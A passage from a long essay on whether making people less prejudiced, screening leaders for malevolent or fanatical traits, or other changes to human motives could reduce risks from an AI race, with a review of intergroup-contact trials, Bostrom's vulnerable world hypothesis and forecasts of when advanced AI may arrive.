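The same problem affects the whole field. Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, about three quarters of which tested brief, inexpensive treatments. The average effect was about 0.36 standard deviations, but it was about 0.19 in the fifth of studies with the most participants. Large trials such as those in the table are therefore more reliable than an average of all published studies.

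| Trial | Participants | Main result | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSource compassion course | About 300 adults in the whole project | More altruism in games and donations | During the programme |
| Mentoring | About 600 German children | Roughly 0.25 standard deviations more prosocial | Two years after it ended |
| Class on eating meat | 1,332 students, with receipts for 495 | Meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of purchases | A few weeks |
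| Implicit bias exercises | 6,321 participants | Immediate improvement disappeared | Hours to days |
| Mixed football teams | 51 Iraqi teams | 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim player | Six months, for training with Muslims |
| Perspective-taking lessons | 6,522 pupils in Turkey | Less violence, more generosity | End of the school year |
| Canvassing on immigration | 6,869 American voters in all | 0.08 standard deviations less hostile | Four months |
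| 25 short treatments | 32,059 Americans | Up to about 10 points less hostile | Two weeks |
| Tango | 4,493 Americans | Warmer feelings, fairer sharing | Up to four months |
| Reordered feeds | 1,256 X users | 2 points warmer | Ten days |

### Could AI unite people as a common outsider?

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from another planet. Some psychologists think AI could have a milder version of this effect. People tend to treat outsiders better when they see them as part of a larger shared group, and machines may remind people that all humans belong to the same group.

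In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) investigated this question in six studies. In the first, 181 people rated how anxious various groups made them. Those who were more anxious about robots tended to be slightly less anxious about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations. In the second, 323 participants read an article saying either that robot workers were on the rise or that this rise was largely a myth. Those who read that robot workers were on the rise were slightly less prejudiced, with differences of about d = 0.2.

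In a third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about having members of other groups as, for example, their doctor or their child's spouse. Half of them also considered a humanoid robot for these roles, and they rated the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In the fourth, participants divided bonuses among workers in an imaginary future community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers, with a typical bonus of about $100. When some workers were robots, the gap was $1.29, which could easily have arisen by chance.

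Across the six studies, the average effect on prejudice was d = 0.26, slightly larger than the national favouritism that Romano and colleagues found. But people who have just considered a robot as a son-in-law may rate any human more highly by comparison, without liking immigrants any better. The bonuses were imaginary, and none of the studies measured whether the effects lasted. In the fifth study, writing about robots led people to identify with more human groups but did not reduce their prejudice on any of three measures. Jackson and colleagues suspect that an absorbing sorting task interfered, and prejudice did fall in the sixth study, which had 607 participants. There seems to be no independent replication.

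Jackson and colleagues' own data from 37 countries also count against the hopeful view. Explicit prejudice rose more in countries that had automated faster over the previous 42 years, and rising unemployment explained part of the pattern. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may blame foreigners unless they see robots as a distinct group and know that machines are taking the jobs. That is a problem for the hopeful view, because much AI is software that people barely notice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* likewise warns that AI could worsen relations between native-born workers and immigrants.

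AI that seems human may not unite people either. *AI induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five studies with robots and virtual assistants. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* explains that people who see AI as emotionally and socially humanlike may start to treat real humans as more like machines and less deserving of care and respect.

People might unite more strongly against AI if it frightened them, but the evidence on frightening outsiders comes mostly from threats by foreign countries. Some scholars think the Soviet Union helped hold Americans together and that long periods of peace let their divisions deepen (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, Kaiser and Seier (2023) found modest support for this among 1,403 Americans. Participants who read about the threat from Russia's invasion of Ukraine rated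 their own party 48.5 points above the other on a 100-point scale, compared with 51.4 points among those who read about raindrops. The first group was also about 6.5 percentage points more willing to compromise in a game for real money, whichever party the other player supported. The researchers measured both effects in the same session.

Experiments about China have been less encouraging. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Rachel Myrick found little evidence from congressional speeches, opinion polls and an experiment that foreign threats reduce polarisation. In *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu showed Americans warnings about China from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The warnings did not make the study's 3,335 Democrats and Republicans warmer towards each other on any of four measures, but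 they did make both groups more supportive of an assertive policy towards China, whoever gave the warning.

One possible explanation is that a threat unites people only if their leaders agree about it. In *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) found that vivid threats reduced polarisation only when combined with agreement among policymakers. The combination also made people more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. In another American experiment, by Nicholas Sambanis and Amber Hye-Yon Lee, a threat strengthened national identity mainly by increasing hostility to the foreign group (summarised in PoliSciData's *External Threat Increases National Identity, But Mostly by Fueling Outgroup Hostility*).

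This kind of unity could make an AI race worse, because it brings Americans together by setting them against a rival. Preventing a race would require a threat that put Americans and Chinese on the same side, and none of these experiments tested such a threat. People might see China's AI as the danger, rather than AI itself, especially if politicians told them so. In the 2019 experiment on messages about an arms race, a warning combined with an appeal to the good of all people changed little.

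### From strangers to rival nations and firms

Several of these programmes changed how participants treated strangers. The German children shared more with other children, the Turkish pupils were kinder to children they had never met, and the Tango players gave more to people from the opposing party. But the stakes were small, and the strangers usually lived in the same country. Giving up a possible lead in AI would be a much larger sacrifice, and a government could not be sure that its rival would do the same.

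The evidence that contact reduces bias between hostile peoples is weaker. Juliana Schroeder and Jane Risen (2016) followed Israeli and Palestinian teenagers who attended a three-week camp together in the United States. The teenagers became more positive about the other side, particularly if they had made a friend there, and kept some of the improvement months after going home. But they had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group.

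Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage (2005) found that young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace camp a year earlier gave more to poor children of the other ethnic group than similar people who had not attended. Full-scale civil war still resumed in 2006, and a few hundred friendlier students had little influence over the army or the rebels.

Researchers have studied rival firms even less. Engineers at these firms already have a lot in common and often move between companies, so dislike may not be the main problem. Lowe's study of cricket leagues suggests that meeting as competitors could make relations worse, while joint work on a safety problem would be more like playing on the same team. American and Chinese researchers could also work together on a safety problem, if the project did not reveal military secrets. As with the Iraqi footballers, though, they might come to trust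 the colleagues they knew but remain just as wary of the other country.

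## Who would have to change, and could it happen in time?

How many people would have to change depends on which danger from AI is the most serious, and that number largely determines how long the change would take. A programme that made a few thousand people kinder could transform the AI race if those people controlled it, but would make little difference if any one of eight billion people could cause a catastrophe alone.

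### One attacker among eight billion

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but he thinks extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities.

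Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation as the world is now organised. At present, states can't watch everybody, no authority reliably settles disputes between them, and people's motives vary enormously. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, so it could fall well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

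He considers changing people's motives, among other safeguards, but expects it to help little against this kind of threat. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. A treatment that removed the motive from 99 percent of them would still leave 80, which is too many if a single attacker can cause that destruction.

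Devastation might take more than one attacker, but even then, reducing the number of potential attackers would lower the risk less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would lower it by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. A weapon that let one person kill a million people might about as easily let him kill a hundred million, or everyone. Suppose devastation takes between 1 and 8,000 attackers, and the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. If there are 8,000 potential attackers, devastation is certain. If there are 4,000, its probability is log 4,000 ÷ log 8,000, or 92 percent. If there are 80, it is 49 percent, so a treatment that worked on 99 percent of them would only cut the risk by about half.

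*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This may well be true, but the number would have to be tiny to make much difference. If only one person in a hundred million had the motive, there would be 80 such people before any treatment began.

Bostrom sees one useful exception, when a new technology is at first so difficult to use that only specialists in certain laboratories can misuse it. Screening those specialists more closely could then provide a few years to prepare other defences. The same could apply to AI systems that can help build a weapon, as long as only a few companies have them and nobody steals or publishes a copy.

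### Leaders in a race, and voters

Far fewer people would have to change if the danger came from a race between states. Bostrom thinks a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks improving relations that much would be difficult, but easier than reforming nearly every potential mass murderer.

An AI race fits this case fairly well, because perhaps a few hundred executives, officials and senior researchers make the decisions that matter most. They might not all have to change. In the race model, removing one team's enmity cut the risk roughly in half, provided its rival knew about the change. But leaders leave office and executives change jobs, so a leader who softened would have to sign an agreement that a harsher successor would find hard to break.

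Bostrom's analysis is more discouraging about harm that comes from millions of ordinary choices. He imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a certain share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 percent to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent. The gain from a slightly dangerous but very profitable AI product would be well above that range.

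Voters could stop such a product by supporting a law against it, which is less demanding than giving it up while everyone else keeps using it. Only a majority would have to support the law. A proposal losing by 48 to 52 would pass if slightly more than 2 percent of voters switched sides. Canvassing had only a small effect on attitudes to immigrants, 0.08 standard deviations, but an effect of that size would move about 3 percent of people across the middle of a bell curve.

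Reaching everybody would be a lot of work, though. Ten minutes with each of 150 million voters is 25 million hours, or a year's work for 12,500 people, not counting travel and unanswered doors. And the law would bind only the country that passed it.

### Screening leaders for dangerous traits

If a few hundred people matter most, it may be easier to choose them carefully than to improve them. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) want to keep power away from people who score very high on four "dark" traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and need constant admiration. Psychopaths are callous and impulsive, and feel no guilt. Sadists enjoy making others suffer. Most people have some of these traits to a small degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned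 only about the extremes.

They expect a malevolent head of an AI project to take more risks, ignore warning signs and make threats more readily. If the project succeeded, he might use an obedient AI to make his rule permanent. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as evidence of what such people do with power, and a study that found American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as war "fairly weak". Historians may also look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

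Testing for these traits is difficult. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most widely used measures, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, manipulation, grandiosity and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both, because they have enough self-control to reach high office. Such people are also less likely to be in prison, where psychologists do much of their research on psychopaths. *Reimagining malevolence* likewise argues that existing tests pick out the most obviously harmful people, who may not be the ones who do the most harm.

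A clever candidate can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Former colleagues would be harder to fool, but he may have charmed them, or he could bribe them. Brain scans might be even harder to fake, for instance if they showed whether he felt pleasure at seeing someone in pain. But researchers would have to develop the scans on diagnosed psychopaths, who probably differ from those who have escaped diagnosis.

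Even a good test would flag mostly harmless people, because dangerous people are rare. Suppose 10 of 500 candidates for important positions are dangerous, and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of each group. It would catch 9 of the 10, but it would also flag 49 of the 490 harmless candidates, so 84 percent of those flagged would be harmless. This might be acceptable if a bad result led only to a closer investigation. It would be much worse if a government could use the test to ban its opponents from office, which Althaus and Baumann also fear.

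Althaus and Baumann compare screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators question former spouses, friends and neighbours. Company boards and governments could extend such checks to the people who run AI projects without waiting for a better test. But the checks would do nothing about leaders already in office, and no country can screen its rival's leaders. Some companies may not want the checks, since a ruthless executive can be good at negotiating. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports little scientific progress since Althaus and Baumann made their proposal.

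### Fanatics who would not change their minds

A test for dark traits would miss many people who do terrible things out of conviction. Althaus's later work, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. As with the members of Aum Shinrikyo, making many of these fanatics less selfish would not make them less dangerous, because they would gladly die for their cause.

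The essay estimates that 500 million to a billion people are fanatics, based mainly on support for ideological violence. The figure is very rough because it depends on the threshold for fanaticism and on what people say in surveys. In the essay's own survey, between 11 and 25 percent of respondents in each of six countries agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, and confirmed in two other answers that some people deserve unbearable pain forever. But the analysis included only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed, and endorsing eternal suffering in answer to an abstract question is very different from being willing to inflict it.

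Some philosophers hope humanity will make its most important decisions after a "long reflection", a period of careful moral discussion before anyone does anything irreversible. The essay argues that fanatical values might survive such a reflection. One popular idea is that AI should give people what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt, and may reject the idea that new knowledge should change his beliefs. An AI that served his ideals faithfully might try to make the world fit his doctrine.

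*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier and shorter statement of the view, makes the same claim about people with malevolent traits who approve of those traits in themselves. It treats ordinary selfishness as a smaller problem. A selfish person doesn't value others' suffering for its own sake, so altruists could pay him to cause less of it. A sadist, or a fanatic who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer, would be much harder to bargain with. If this is right, ordinary selfishness matters a good deal during a race to build advanced AI, but much less once somebody controls it.

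The argument shows only that reflection might fail. The longer essay accepts that many fanatics can reform, and that many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning or giving in to pressure. West Germany became a stable democracy within a generation of Nazism, although only after military defeat and occupation. Where reform fails, the essay mainly proposes keeping advanced AI away from fanatics by controlling computing power and improving protection against theft and coups, which doesn't require the fanatics to change.

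Looking only for fanatics could also make people overlook dangers on their own side. A reader's comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that people who see their own worldview as rational and benevolent can support mass violence too. It gives the example of Indonesia, where Western powers encouraged the killers of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966 and gave them intelligence. Every test for extremism might miss an official who was sure that his democracy had to win the AI race no matter the consequences.

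### When might advanced AI arrive?

The best-known forecasts of fast AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

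In its next update, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts had become slightly shorter and gave a simple way to calculate them. Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as productive as they would be without it, a gain of 1. He expected this gain to double every five months, and the Automated Coder to arrive when programmers were 20 times as productive, a gain of 19. Reaching 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from the summer of 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

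His starting figure is uncertain, but changing it doesn't move the result much. Anthropic's employees thought they were four times as productive, while a study by the research organisation METR suggested an improvement of at most 20 percent. With the same doubling time, the employees' figure gives a date of autumn 2027 and METR's gives spring 2029. The result depends more on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling at this speed, which nobody can check in advance.

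The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might develop. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The group judged that real progress had been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, is more cautious and gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

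An Automated Coder would fall short of advanced AI, but the group expects it to speed up the research that leads there. The group also forecasts a later milestone beyond advanced AI, a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

The slowest prominent forecasts come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' figures together imply a roughly 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050.

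Part of the gap of more than twenty years comes from different definitions. The panel's AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Automated Coder only has to write software. But the experts also disagree about the pace itself. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of its first results, says that they differ widely about the speed of AI progress.

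### A time budget

People would have to change before the important decisions about AI are made, and those decisions may come years before advanced AI itself. The table gives rough estimates of how long each method would take if serious work began in January 2027.

| Method | Time before it could have much effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion campaign | Months, but the effect may fade | 2027 |
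| Background checks on leaders | One or two years | 2028 |
| National law | One to several years | 2028 to 2032 |
| New drug, if researchers find a candidate | About ten years | Late 2030s |
| School reform | Ten to twenty years | 2037 to 2047 |
| Embryo selection | At least 25 years | 2052 or later |

If the AI Futures Project is right, only the first three methods have much chance of helping before companies automate their own programming. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, there could be time for every method except embryo selection.

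A law can take longer than politicians expect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties apply later. A treaty would also need rivals to agree, although the Montreal Protocol took effect less than two years after governments adopted it.

Drugs are slower because companies have to show that they are safe and effective. In 2024, American regulators declined to approve MDMA as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress, about twenty years after the first modern trials in patients began. MDMA already existed and the illness was recognised, whereas developers of a drug for excessive partiality would have to start without a promising candidate or an agreed way to measure success.

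School reform takes time because teachers have to be trained and pupils then have to grow up. A child who starts a new programme at age six in 2030 will be able to vote in 2042, and is unlikely to run a government or an AI company until decades later.

Embryo selection would be slow, because a child whose parents choose the embryo in 2027 will turn 25 in about 2052. The effect on the population would also be tiny. According to Althaus and Baumann, 2 to 8 percent of newborns in several Western countries come from IVF. If all of those parents chose the embryo with the highest genetic score for agreeableness out of ten, and the score explained 1 percent of the differences in agreeableness between people, the generation's average agreeableness would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

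More powerful genetic methods would take longer. Althaus and Baumann quote the writer Gwern's guess that around 2035 a well-funded research project might be able to build a complete human genome for $10 million to $30 million. Even if the project produced a healthy baby that same year, the child would not turn 25 until 2060. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but the child would still take as long to grow up.

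### What a slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies kept their promises to slow down, there would be more time. At the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's calculation leaves about 17 months. Halving the speed of progress from then would add another 17 and move the date to autumn 2029. This could be enough to pass a law or introduce background checks, but not to test a new drug.

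A complete halt of ten years would move the date to 2038, when a drug might be ready and the first pupils from reformed schools would be reaching adulthood. For embryo selection to contribute, the halt would have to last about 24 years. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a halt, progress might be unusually fast when it ended, and some of the added time could be lost.

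A longer wait for advanced AI might also weaken fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they reject inconvenient evidence and struggle to form broad alliances, so they fall further behind open societies over time. A slowdown that bound only the open societies could reverse this advantage.

As with the plan to make people smarter before machines, the main difficulty is that states would have to agree on a long halt before the slower methods had changed anybody. The quick methods could help here, even if their effects do not last. A persuasion campaign that fades after four months can still change the result of a vote held in the third month, and a law or treaty passed that way stays in force afterward.
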